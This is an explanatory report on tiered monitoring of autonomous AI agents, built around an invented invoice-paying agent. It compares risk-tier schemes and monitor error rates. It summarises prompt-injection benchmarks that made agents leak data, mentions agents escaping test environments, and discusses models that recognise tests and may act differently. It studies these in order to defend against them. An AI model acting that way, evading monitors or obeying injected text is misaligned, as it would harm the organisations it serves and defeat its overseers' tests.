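# Monitoring autonomous AI agents in tiers, from pre-deployment tests to live operation

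## The three layers of monitoring and the terms they need

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as opening a file, querying a database, sending an email or moving money. Someone gives it a task in ordinary words, and it works through many steps without further instruction. Monitoring an agent means gathering evidence about its behaviour and using that evidence to decide how closely people should oversee it. Developers can test the agent before it does real work. Operators can read the records of that work afterwards. A program, or occasionally a person, can also check a run step by step while there is still time to stop it. A tiered scheme uses the evidence from these three layers to assign the agent a single tier, which sets how much oversight it gets. Here a higher tier number means more oversight.

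Monitoring has become pressing because agents increasingly change things as well as look them up. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which modify something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figures come from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It covered 177,436 tools from public servers built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. The researchers used a language model to sort the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and action tools. Human checkers agreed with the sorting 81% of the time.

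The percentages are shares of monthly downloads. Among the tools that developers have published, only 36% act. A download records an installation, not how often an agent calls the tool, and the researchers could match only 3,854 of their 19,388 servers to download data. They warn that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. (UK AISI's summary page, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting value as 24% in one caption.) The figure is decent evidence of the direction of developers' interest but weak evidence of how much acting agents do in production. A narrower count from the same study is closer to the example below. Public servers with some ability to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

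One way to monitor an agent is to have a person approve its steps, and many firms do something similar. In a survey cited in *How are AI agents used?*, 68% of deployers restricted their agents, typically to at most ten steps before a human intervened. This gets more expensive as runs become longer and more numerous. Srikumar and Nguyen point to the cost of storing every tool call and the risk of overwhelming reviewers with alerts, and they recommend heavy monitoring only where the risk is high. Firms therefore need a way to identify high-risk agents.

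### Agents, configurations and runs

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and its scaffolding together. A test therefore applies to a configuration, meaning the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and scaffolding. Raising an agent's spending limit creates a new configuration, even though the model is the same.

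A tool call is a request that the model writes and the surrounding software executes, such as "look up order 5521" or "pay this supplier". The software returns the result to the model as text, which affects what the model does next. A run is one attempt at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of a run. Terms vary. Anthropic calls a run a "trial" and its record a "transcript".

The record of a run can differ from what happened in the world. In an example from Anthropic, a flight-booking agent ends its transcript by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A monitor that reads only the agent's closing message would not detect a missing reservation.

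Runs of the same task also differ, because the model's output determines at each step which tool comes next. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that succeeds three times in four will pass three tests in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The order of steps matters too. In an example from the same paper, an agent reads a database and then emails someone outside the company, which may leak data even though each step is harmless by itself.

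### The invoice agent

The rest of this report uses one example, in which the agent, the company that owns it and all the numbers are invented. The agent reads supplier invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays them. It handles one invoice per run and makes 2,000 runs a day. Each run has 40 steps, where a step is one tool call together with the reasoning that led to it, so the company could in principle inspect 80,000 steps a day.

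In a good run, the agent opens the invoice, finds the order, compares the two line by line, checks the bank details against the supplier register and submits the payment. In a bad run, it pays twice, pays the wrong amount or sends money to a fraudster's account listed on a forged invoice. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions among the actions that are hard to undo, so the timing of a warning is unusually important for this agent.

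### What separates the layers

| Layer | Unit observed | When the signal arrives | What people can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment evaluation | A test run of one configuration | Usually days or weeks before real work starts | The configuration, or the decision to release it |
| Deployment telemetry | Many real runs, singly or in aggregate | Minutes to weeks after a run has ended | Later runs, and sometimes the damage |
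| In-flight indicator | One step, read with the steps before it | Usually within seconds, during the run | The rest of the run |

Before release, the company can test the invoice agent on a few hundred invoices, including forged ones, whose correct handling the company already knows. These tests reveal the kinds of failure the company thought to include. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes the same division, with tests before deployment catching known kinds of failure and monitoring in production detecting new ones and shifts in the incoming data.

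Telemetry can show patterns that no single run contains. Suppose that payments above €5,000 need a manager's approval, and that over a month the share of payments just under €5,000 climbs from 2% to 6%. Each run might still pass inspection. However, telemetry reveals such patterns only after the runs have happened. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) describes the usual tools for logging agent behaviour as "inherently retrospective", because they gather data for later inspection and don't directly affect the run that produced it.

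An in-flight indicator can have that effect. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes such a monitor as a loop that adds each new event to the record of the run and checks the record so far against every safety rule. If the record breaks a rule, the monitor pauses the agent, rolls the action back or escalates. If the verdict is unclear, it increments a counter and continues.

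Checking this often takes time. In *StepGuard* (2026), a guard model that inspects every tool call took about 0.6 seconds per call. On a benchmark whose tasks averaged 4.22 calls, that came to 2.5 seconds per task, roughly 7% of total running time. At the same speed, checking the invoice agent's 40 steps would take 24 seconds per invoice. Checking a day's runs would take a little over 13 hours, which the company would have to spread across parallel machines.

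A harder case for the boundary between telemetry and in-flight indicators is a reviewer, human or automated, who reads the full record of each invoice run within 30 minutes of its end. This is telemetry, because the run is over by the time the reviewer opens the record and none of its steps can be changed. A vendor might well sell such a quick review as real-time oversight. If the company's bank holds payments until an evening batch, the reviewer may still manage to cancel one. That is useful, but it corrects the outcome without changing the run, and it depends on the bank's timetable.

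A monitor's speed matters only relative to the length of the run. Suppose another agent's runs last six hours, and the same reviewer reads along half an hour behind the latest step. The delay is the same, but this is an in-flight indicator because the reviewer can halt the rest of the run.

A signal that arrives during the run can still come too late to prevent the most important step. If the invoice agent pays at step 38 and the check examines that step only after the money has gone, stopping the agent prevents only the last two steps, which matter little. The framework of Kaptein and colleagues avoids this by evaluating each proposed action, given the path so far, before the agent takes it.

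### Kinds of evidence, not periods of time

The three layers are kinds of evidence, and they don't correspond neatly to a sequence of tests, launch and then monitoring. Some official usage does divide the work by period. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation.

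Lu (2026) explains in *Safe AI Evaluation* why a test run can itself need live monitoring. Unlike most ordinary programs, an agent can change its strategy partway through a test to get a better score. It can plan again, try another tool, search elsewhere or hand part of the work to another agent. The test often sets a goal without prescribing a method, so if the intended route doesn't work, a way out of the test environment becomes useful. The testers may also have deliberately relaxed some safeguards to see the behaviour those safeguards normally suppress. The agent can then harm organisations that have no part in the test, as in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face.

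Lu therefore wants stopping conditions for test runs: activity must stop if it could affect real systems or people outside the environment, if it exceeds the agreed limits, or if the evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. For example, someone might test the invoice agent with a pretend bank but accidentally leave a working bank credential in the configuration, so the agent starts making real payments. A check on the destination of each payment call would catch this during the run, whereas the test score would arrive after the money had left. The same warning may deserve a different response in a test than in live operation. Lu allows an expected failure to continue inside a safely contained environment so that evaluators can see what the agent does next, but in live operation the company would block it.

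Pre-deployment testing can also continue after release. Anthropic recommends that teams turn tests an agent passes reliably into a regression suite and run it continuously to catch any decline. Six months after launch, the suite still produces the pre-deployment kind of evidence, because it runs known tasks under controlled conditions. The term "pre-deployment" fits badly by then, but the evidence has the same strengths and blind spots as before release.

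No layer replaces another. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, treats runtime monitoring as necessary but not a substitute for the evidence gathered before and after it. The review also finds that most monitoring papers specify local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and records that an auditor could use.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

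A monitor can miss bad runs, and it can flag harmless ones. Three ratios describe how often it does each. Suppose that on one day 20 of the invoice agent's 2,000 runs are truly bad, and that a monitor sorts the runs like this:

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 99 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 1,881 | 1,885 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags (99 of 1,980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad (16 of 115, or about 14%).

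When harmless runs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, six in seven alarms from a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate are false, because even 5% of the harmless runs is a lot of runs. A reader would probably not guess this from the two rates alone. Precision can fall sharply even if the monitor doesn't change. If the number of bad runs falls from 20 a day to 2, the same recall and false alarm rate give a precision of under 2%.

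A false alarm rate needs a unit, because rates per run and per step can differ widely. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) measures how often a guard intervenes per run, using records in which the agent was doing its task correctly. The guard judges each record five times because a language model's verdict can vary. An in-flight monitor often has a rate per step instead. At 1% per step, about a third of harmless 40-step runs would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%), and 80,000 steps a day would produce around 800 false alarms. To match the 5% per run in the table, the monitor's rate would have to be about 0.13% per step. The per-run figures assume that false alarms occur independently across steps. If they cluster in a few odd invoices, fewer runs are affected, though the total number of alarms stays the same.

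Recall is the hardest of the three to measure in practice. The company can calculate precision by investigating the 115 alarms, but it wouldn't know about the four missed runs, which appear in the table only because the data are invented. To measure recall, it would have to look for bad runs among the 1,885 that raised no alarm, or plant bad runs in advance and count how many the monitor catches.

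## Assigning a starting tier from what the agent can do

Before the company first tests the invoice agent, it has to decide how many tests to run and how much of each run to record. It makes these decisions by assigning the agent a starting tier, which sets the level of oversight. Because it hasn't observed the agent's behaviour yet, it bases the tier on the agent's ability to read invoices, query the order database and send money. The company can change the tier later in response to observed behaviour, but it won't be able to study the agent's tool calls from the first month if it didn't log them.

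Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, describe a three-tier scheme for banks in which an agent's tier determines how heavily it is tested and monitored. Tier 1 is the riskiest, the reverse of the numbering used here. A Tier 1 agent must pass tests with prompt injection (text planted in the agent's reading material to give it new instructions) and tests of boundary values for every tool parameter. It must also supply at least 500 samples of its written reasoning as a baseline. Agents in the lowest tier skip the adversarial tests and need 50 samples. After release, software compares a Tier 1 agent's standing instructions with the registered version at every run, but only weekly for the lowest tier.

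A tier, like a test result, applies to a specific configuration of an agent. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that a product in a sandbox with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with production credentials. The company would therefore learn fairly little from a vendor's own rating of its invoice software. Hsu and colleagues also note that the US banking agencies' model risk guidance of April 2026 excludes agents, so American banks can't simply take a tiering scheme from it.

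IMDA, a Singapore government agency that publishes guidance on AI governance, names three factors that affect the risk of an agent's actions: the scope of those actions, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy. These factors are a sensible minimum for judging the published schemes, and the first scheme covers only part of this minimum.

### The Agency-Risk Index

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework of the same name for governing agents while they run. It came from the model risk management group at the bank Barclays. Five of its six parts observe or restrain the agent: a log of its reasoning and actions, permission checks, rules about the order of steps, drift detection and graded containment. The sixth, the Agency-Risk Index (ARI), determines how much of this oversight an agent gets and how often the monitors check it.

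The index has three dimensions with four criteria each:

- Autonomy covers planning, goal management, the use of tools and other resources, and decision authority.
- Adaptability covers changes of strategy, learning from results, response to new environments, and adjustment to whoever the agent is dealing with.
- Continuity covers memory, context carried between sessions, the complexity of the state the agent tracks, and accumulated knowledge.

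An assessor scores each criterion from 0 to 3 against written descriptions. For decision authority, 0 means that a person approves every action, 2 means that the agent acts alone within set limits and escalates exceptions, and 3 means that it decides everything and reports afterwards. The index is then

ARI = ⅓ × (autonomy/12 + adaptability/12 + continuity/12)

which is the same as adding up all twelve scores and dividing by 36. Agents up to 0.25 fall in the first tier, those up to 0.50 in the second, those up to 0.75 in the third and the rest in the fourth.

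Suppose an assessor gives the invoice agent 9 of 12 for autonomy, with 3 for planning, because it replans when an invoice doesn't match its order, and 2 for each of the other criteria. Adaptability gets 4, one point per criterion. Continuity gets 6, because the agent keeps notes on suppliers between runs but otherwise tracks only the current invoice. The total is 19 out of 36, or 0.53, which puts the agent in the third tier.

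The agent's score is barely high enough for its tier. A total of 18 gives exactly 0.50, which is still in the second tier, so an assessor who rated the agent's planning a 2 would have placed it one tier lower.

Averaging causes a worse problem than close calls. Suppose an agent scores 12 of 12 for autonomy and zero for both adaptability and continuity. It sets its own goals and finds its own tools, and nobody reviews its actions until afterwards, but it never learns and it forgets everything between runs. Its index is 12/36, or 0.33, which puts it in the second tier, below the invoice agent. Forgetting everything between runs does little to limit the harm if the agent can empty a bank account in one run.

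Wang and colleagues defend the equal weights by arguing that each dimension calls for different oversight: authorization controls for autonomy, behavioural monitoring for adaptability, and checks on what the agent stores for continuity. If so, the natural conclusion is to keep three separate scores and let each one trigger its own controls, because an average doesn't show which kind of oversight an agent needs.

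The index also has no criterion for harm. The invoice agent gets 19 points whether its typical invoice is for €50 or €500,000, and whether or not the bank can recall a payment. MI9 does include financial exposure and ease of recovery, but in a separate example table for choosing a response once something has gone wrong, after the company has already decided how closely to monitor the agent.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) does nearly the opposite, basing its four tiers on the likely consequences of failure, from "critical" for irreversible harm down to "low" for output that people can easily verify. It places the management of financial accounts one step below critical, as significant but recoverable. That rating fits a duplicate payment to an honest supplier better than a payment to a fraudster. The paper lists typical uses but gives no scoring procedure, and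 the tiers barely depend on how freely the agent acts.

### Multiplying impact by autonomy

The inherent risk score of Narayanan and Nagaraj uses both kinds of information:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the worst harm from a wrong or manipulated output. A 5 means the agent makes recommendations to a human decision-maker, and a 10 means it can, for example, write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. Autonomy runs from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). The tool score is the sum of the weights of the agent's tools, capped at 20. A tool's weight is 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an external service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones.

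R can therefore reach 38. The cut-offs are 40% and 75% of that maximum, so agents scoring below 15.2 go in the lowest tier and those scoring 28.5 or above go in the highest.

The invoice agent might get an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 4, the level at which a person reviews only exceptions. Its payment tool adds 5 to the tool score. Two tools that make reversible changes, one for drafting payments and one for annotating the ledger, together add 5. An external exchange-rate service adds 1, and the order database and supplier register add 0.5 each, for a total of 12. The agent's overall score is R = 0.6 × (7 × 4) + 0.4 × 12 = 21.6, which puts it in the middle tier.

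This result is more robust than the index's 0.53, because any impact score from 5 to 9 leaves the agent in the middle tier if the other scores stay fixed. Unlike averaging, multiplication also reflects that autonomy matters more when the stakes are higher.

With autonomy at 1, however, R can't exceed 14 (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20), so an agent whose every action needs approval always lands in the lowest tier, even if it wires millions. That is fine if the approver reads what they approve, but Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the problems of keeping a human in the loop. If a tired manager approved all of the invoice agent's payments without reading them, the agent's score would drop from 21.6 to 9.0 without the agent becoming any safer. Hsu and colleagues offer a useful test, in which a claim about an agent's autonomy fails if the approval logs show reflexive acceptance.

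#### Can tool breadth raise a tier?

Narayanan and Nagaraj worry that an agent with a long list of harmless tools could score too high. Their example is a log indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. If the formula simply added the tool weights to impact times autonomy, the indexer would score 32 and look like a serious threat. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in the lowest tier.

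Adding tools can move an agent up a tier if its score is already close to the boundary, despite the claimed proof that tool breadth alone can never do so. The proof shows only that tools can't lift an agent out of the lowest tier when almost all of its score comes from them, because they contribute at most 8 points and the boundary is 15.2. For example, an agent with impact 7 and autonomy 3 earns 12.6 points before tools. Twelve internal read-only tools bring it to 15.0, in the lowest tier, and two more bring it to 15.4, in the middle tier.

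In the paper's own inventory of 17 invented agents, seven would drop a tier without the tool term, including two of the four in the top tier. Usually the severity of the tools, as well as their number, raises the tier, and arguably it should. But the claim shouldn't reassure anyone that adding read-only tools has no effect on the tier.

The reverse worry seems more serious, that the tool score can rank an agent with many harmless tools above one with a few dangerous tools. The log indexer's capped tool score is 20, while the inventory's trade execution agent gets 13. Four irreversible tools also reach the cap, so a fifth adds nothing. The formula scores each tool separately, but the leak described by Kaptein and colleagues, in which an agent reads a database and then emails an outsider, needs two tools together.

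### Scoring reversibility, reach and data separately

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, including several that the other two schemes omit or include only as part of a weight. For reversibility, 1 means that people can fully undo the agent's actions and 3 means that the effects are irreversible or cascading. System reach runs from a single internal system to third-party systems, and data sensitivity runs from public data to regulated data or a firm's most valuable secrets. Two further dimensions, aggregation risk and data egress paths, come closer to capturing the database-and-email problem because they cover what the agent could piece together and the routes by which data could leave.

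Liu and colleagues put an agent in the highest of three tiers if it scores a 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous, however low its other scores are. Their example is a decision support system that only advises people but handles regulated data. Its average score is just 1.42, but its 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the top tier.

The framework also computes an average, supposedly to separate the low tier from the medium one. Going by the published rules, the highest score determines the tier and the average never changes it, because the low tier requires a 1 on every dimension and any agent with a 2 is already medium.

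The invoice agent gets a 3 for action authority, because it executes transactions, and a 3 for system reach, because it sends instructions to a bank. Either score is enough to put it in the top tier.

| | Wang and colleagues | Narayanan and Nagaraj | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Four criteria | One score, 1 to 5 | One dimension, plus a separate five-level scale |
| Learning and memory | Eight criteria | Not scored | Memory only |
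| Size of harm | Not scored | Impact, 1 to 10 | Blast radius |
| Reversibility | Not scored | Only through tool weights | Own dimension |
| System reach | Not scored directly | Only through tool weights | Own dimension |
| Data sensitivity | Not scored | Not scored | Own dimension |
| Combining rule | Average | Weighted sum with a capped tool score | Highest score |
| Invoice agent | Third of four tiers | Middle of three | Highest of three |

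Taking the highest score fixes the fault in the averaging scheme, but it pushes agents into higher tiers. Of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score, four land in the top tier and none in the lowest. Even a chatbot that answers questions from internal documents counts as medium. They anticipate the objection that this is too restrictive and reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. That seems right for deciding whether to worry about an agent. It is less helpful for assigning a limited number of reviewers, because when most of a company's agents are in the same tier, reviewers can't use the tier to decide which to check first.

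Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, had a similar problem when they rated the security of five open-source AI projects. Under their strictest rule, one weak control cancelled the benefit of all the strong ones. All five projects received the worst possible score, and strengthening their controls did not change it. They recommend testing a scheme on a small set of representative projects before using it, and treating it as too strict if more than about 90% of the ratings are the worst possible. A company could do the same with a sample of its agents.

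### Validation and agreement between assessors

None of the three schemes comes with evidence that agents in higher tiers cause more harm. Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.81% of violations. A language model wrote the scenarios, and the test evaluated the monitors, so it can't show whether the index sorts agents well. The formula also can't produce the index value of 0.71 given in one of their examples, because twelve whole-number scores can give 25/36 (0.69) or 26/36 (0.72) but nothing in between.

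Narayanan and Nagaraj used their 17 invented agents to simulate how one agent's failure spreads to others and whether a monitor detects changed reasoning. The simulation took the risk scores as inputs and did not test them. Narayanan and Nagaraj say a real deployment would need to calibrate the cap on the tool score against operational data. Liu and colleagues offer illustrative profiles. To test whether the tiers predict incidents, researchers could score a few hundred agents before release, wait a year and count the incidents in each tier.

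All three are also untested for agreement between assessors. Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation, and one of their own profiles illustrates the problem. They describe transaction agents as systems that execute purchases and payments, but give their typical transaction agent a 1 for action authority, which the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory agents. By the rubric's wording it should get a 3, which would move the agent from the medium tier to the highest.

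In the closest measurement, by Huang and colleagues, two assessors rated 15 security controls in each of two projects from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores for 18 of the 30 items (60%) and were within one point on 29 (96.7%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.41, or 0.73 when weighted to penalise large disagreements much more than small ones. The assessors mostly differed where documentation described a practice but no file in the project proved that anyone enforced it.

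A one-point disagreement between assessors could change the invoice agent's tier, because its total is one point above a boundary. Suppose a second assessor matches the first on 60% of the index's twelve criteria and otherwise differs by a point, up or down with equal chance. The second total would fall below 19 about 41% of the time, which would move the agent to the second tier. This estimate assumes that errors are independent and that agents are about as easy to score as security controls, which nobody has checked. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula would be less sensitive to such disagreements here. The invoice agent would change tier only if the second assessor scored both impact and autonomy a point higher, which gives 28.8.

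When a case is unclear, Huang and colleagues assume the weaker control. The index equivalent is to take the higher of the two risk scores on each criterion. Under the same assumptions, this would raise the invoice agent's score from 19 to 21 or 22, well short of the 28 needed for the fourth tier.

The company could also start any agent that can take an irreversible action without prior approval in the third tier or above, whatever its average. This minimum would apply to the forgetful agent that scored 0.33, without putting every agent that touches a third-party system in the top tier. The invoice agent starts in the third of four tiers under either rule.

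## Testing the agent before deployment

Because the invoice agent is in the third tier, the company needs to test it thoroughly before letting it pay anyone. The company freezes the agent's configuration, draws test tasks from the work the agent will do, adds rare and hostile cases, and runs each task several times. It then scores the agent's actions as well as its results, and stores the behaviour profile as a baseline.

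*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of other developers, conducted between April and November 2025. Fifteen of the teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring in production and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users. Of the 31 survey respondents who described their methods, 74% had people check the agent's output and 52% used a language model as a judge. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and leans towards the researchers' own contacts.

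The teams had understandable reasons. In regulated fields, collecting and labelling test data took months, and for some tasks the right answer is known only later. One insurance agent's mistakes showed up only as financial losses or delayed approvals for patients. The invoice agent has the same problem, because the company may discover a duplicate payment only when an honest supplier returns it. Many of the teams limited the damage by giving their agents read-only access or having an expert approve each action. The company can't give read-only access to an agent whose job is to pay people, so it needs a proper test more than those teams did.

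### Building the test set

Freezing the configuration means recording everything that could change the agent's behaviour, down to the software build. This includes the scaffolding, which can affect test results. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned real work from seven companies into the 94 tasks of the *AlphaEval* benchmark and ran them on 14 combinations of model and scaffolding. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code, the best result, but only 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. Three repeat runs of the best combination gave a margin of error of about two points, so chance probably doesn't explain gaps this large. Newer models have since replaced these and the scores are dated, but a company still shouldn't assume that a test result will hold if the scaffolding changes.

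Drawing test tasks from the intended work is hard because people leave out what seems obvious to them. Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company. One clinical data firm first described its task as converting Word documents into a structured format, but meetings revealed four linked reasoning steps, including working out which trial phase each rule applied to. Similarly, the description "match the invoice and pay it" could easily leave out a rule that credit notes reduce the next payment.

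The company could draw 600 invoices at random from the past quarter and use its clerks' decisions, checked for mistakes, as the correct answers. But if one invoice in a thousand is forged, a sample of 600 will probably contain none. The company therefore adds, say, 100 forged invoices and reports their results separately. It should also add invoices with no valid order, which the agent should not process. When *AlphaEval*'s procurement problems had no feasible solution, agents usually invented a "best effort" answer instead of reporting that no solution existed.

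Each invoice also needs repeat runs. If the agent mishandles an invoice one time in ten, a single run has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while ten runs have about a 65% chance.

### Scoring actions as well as results

A test that checks only whether the right supplier received the right amount can pass an agent that behaved badly along the way. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They built 328 cases from 76 office tasks. Each case had one piece of hostile content planted in the user's message, an uploaded file, a web page, an add-on "skill" (a bundle of instructions and scripts), the agent's stored memory or an outside tool service. Before any run, they defined what counted as a finished task and, separately, which actions or effects counted as unsafe, such as leaking data or deleting files. Failed attempts at unsafe actions also counted.

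Every case then ran once on each of 20 configurations, which combined four kinds of scaffolding with five models. Each of the resulting 6,560 runs used fake credentials and a fresh environment.

| | Task completed | Task not completed | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,344 | 117 | 4,461 |
| Safe or inconclusive | 1,805 | 294 | 2,099 |
| Total | 6,149 | 411 | 6,560 |

A test that scored only the result would have passed 94% of these runs, but 71% of the runs it passed would have been unsafe. Unsafe runs finished their tasks more often than the others (97% against 86%), although the others include runs that broke down before anyone could judge them. Choosing the configuration with the highest completion rate wouldn't have helped, because it was unsafe in 90% of the runs it completed.

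Every test case contained an attack written to fit its task, so the 68% unsafe rate doesn't estimate everyday risk. The comparison between completion and safety is more useful. An attack's success also depended heavily on its route. Instructions hidden in an add-on skill succeeded in 99% of the relevant runs, while instructions similarly hidden in a tool service succeeded in 47%. So the company would learn fairly little from testing the invoice agent with forged PDFs about how it handles hostile text returned by its exchange-rate service.

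A safe run isn't evidence of resistance if the agent never opened the attachment containing the hostile instruction. When Zhou and colleagues excluded inconclusive runs, and safe runs in which they couldn't confirm that the agent had either encountered the planted content or explicitly defended against it, the unsafe rate rose from 68% to 76%.

The scorer should check whether the invoice agent compared the bank details with the supplier register before paying, and whether it retried a payment the bank had refused. A run that skips the register check fails even if it pays the right account.

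The same records supply the baseline with which the company will later compare live behaviour. The company stores how many steps each run took, which tools the agent called and in what order, how often it passed an invoice to a person, and how these figures varied between runs. It should leave the hostile cases out of the baseline, which would otherwise reflect a workload with a forged invoice in one run out of seven.

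### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the agent handles all 600 ordinary invoices correctly. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails occasionally can get through 600 runs by luck. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% standard rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

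p ≈ 3/n

With 600 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.5%. At 2,000 runs a day, the company could still have ten bad runs a day. It would need about 6,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one bad run a day. A single failure in the original 600 would raise the bound to about 0.8%, or 16 bad runs a day.

The real bound is usually higher than 3/n, because the formula assumes 600 separate cases and a perfect scorer. If the company tests 200 invoices three times each, and the agent always treats a given invoice the same way, the company has only 200 independent results. The bound is then 1.5%, or 30 bad runs a day. If the scorer detects only 80% of failures, the bound from 600 separate invoices rises from 0.5% to about 0.63%.

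If the agent has no failures on 100 different forged invoices, it may still fall for up to 3% of forgeries. At two forged invoices a day, that allows about one successful fraud every 17 days. This is a much tighter limit on fraud than the 600 ordinary invoices could give, for a sixth of the effort. However, it holds only if the company's forgeries are as good as the fraudsters', which I would not assume of any test the company designs itself.

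### Forecasting failures that the sample doesn't contain

An ordinary test records whether each query produced a bad output. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from a small sample of queries by estimating the probability that each one would produce a bad output. They do this either by sampling many outputs or by calculating the probability of a particular output directly. A query with a 1% chance of causing a failure will usually pass an ordinary test, but it suggests that a larger set of queries would contain worse ones.

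The researchers examine how this probability grows for the worst query as the sample gets larger. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for many distributions the worst score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries in the deployment.

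Suppose the agent fails 0.1% of the time on the worst of 100 invoices and 1% of the time on the worst of 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log p has fallen from 3 to 2. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in invoices, it would be 1.33 for 10,000 invoices and 0.89 for 100,000. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 4.6% and 13%, so the next 50 days of work probably include an invoice that the agent gets wrong one time in eight.

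Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 attempts to extract dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were. That is good for a forecast of this kind, but an operator who expects one bad payment a day could still see ten.

The main assumption is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which would no longer be true if fraudsters adapted to the agent. The line also depends on only ten points, and the researchers checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They tested Claude models from 2024 on single queries and multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown whether the pattern holds for 40-step runs.

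Finding out would also take many runs. Testing 1,000 invoices 100 times each would take 100,000 runs, as many as 50 days of normal work. If fewer than ten of the invoices ever caused a failure, the company wouldn't have enough points for the fit.

### Agents that recognise a test

The 3/n bound and the forecasts assume that the agent behaves in a test as it would at work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could make this assumption false. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. OpenAI says in a post that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which look for behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users want.

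*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. The researchers asked a separate copy of the model whether a record came from a test, searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and searched for "metagaming", which is reasoning about the oversight process.

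| Measure | Traditional tests | Production conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels the record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The copy achieved its nearly perfect detection rate by answering a direct question with the whole record in front of it. That doesn't mean the model thought about being in a test every time, much less that it changed its behaviour. The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In an invoice test, the clues might be round amounts, invented supplier names or an empty ledger.

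Still, in the worst case, the 600 clean runs would provide almost no evidence that the agent is safe. If an agent recognised 99% of tests and behaved well whenever it did, only about six of the runs would be informative, and six clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%. Nobody has shown that any agent is this strategic about invoices, but the company can't use the 3/n bound to distinguish such an agent from an honest one, however many runs it adds.

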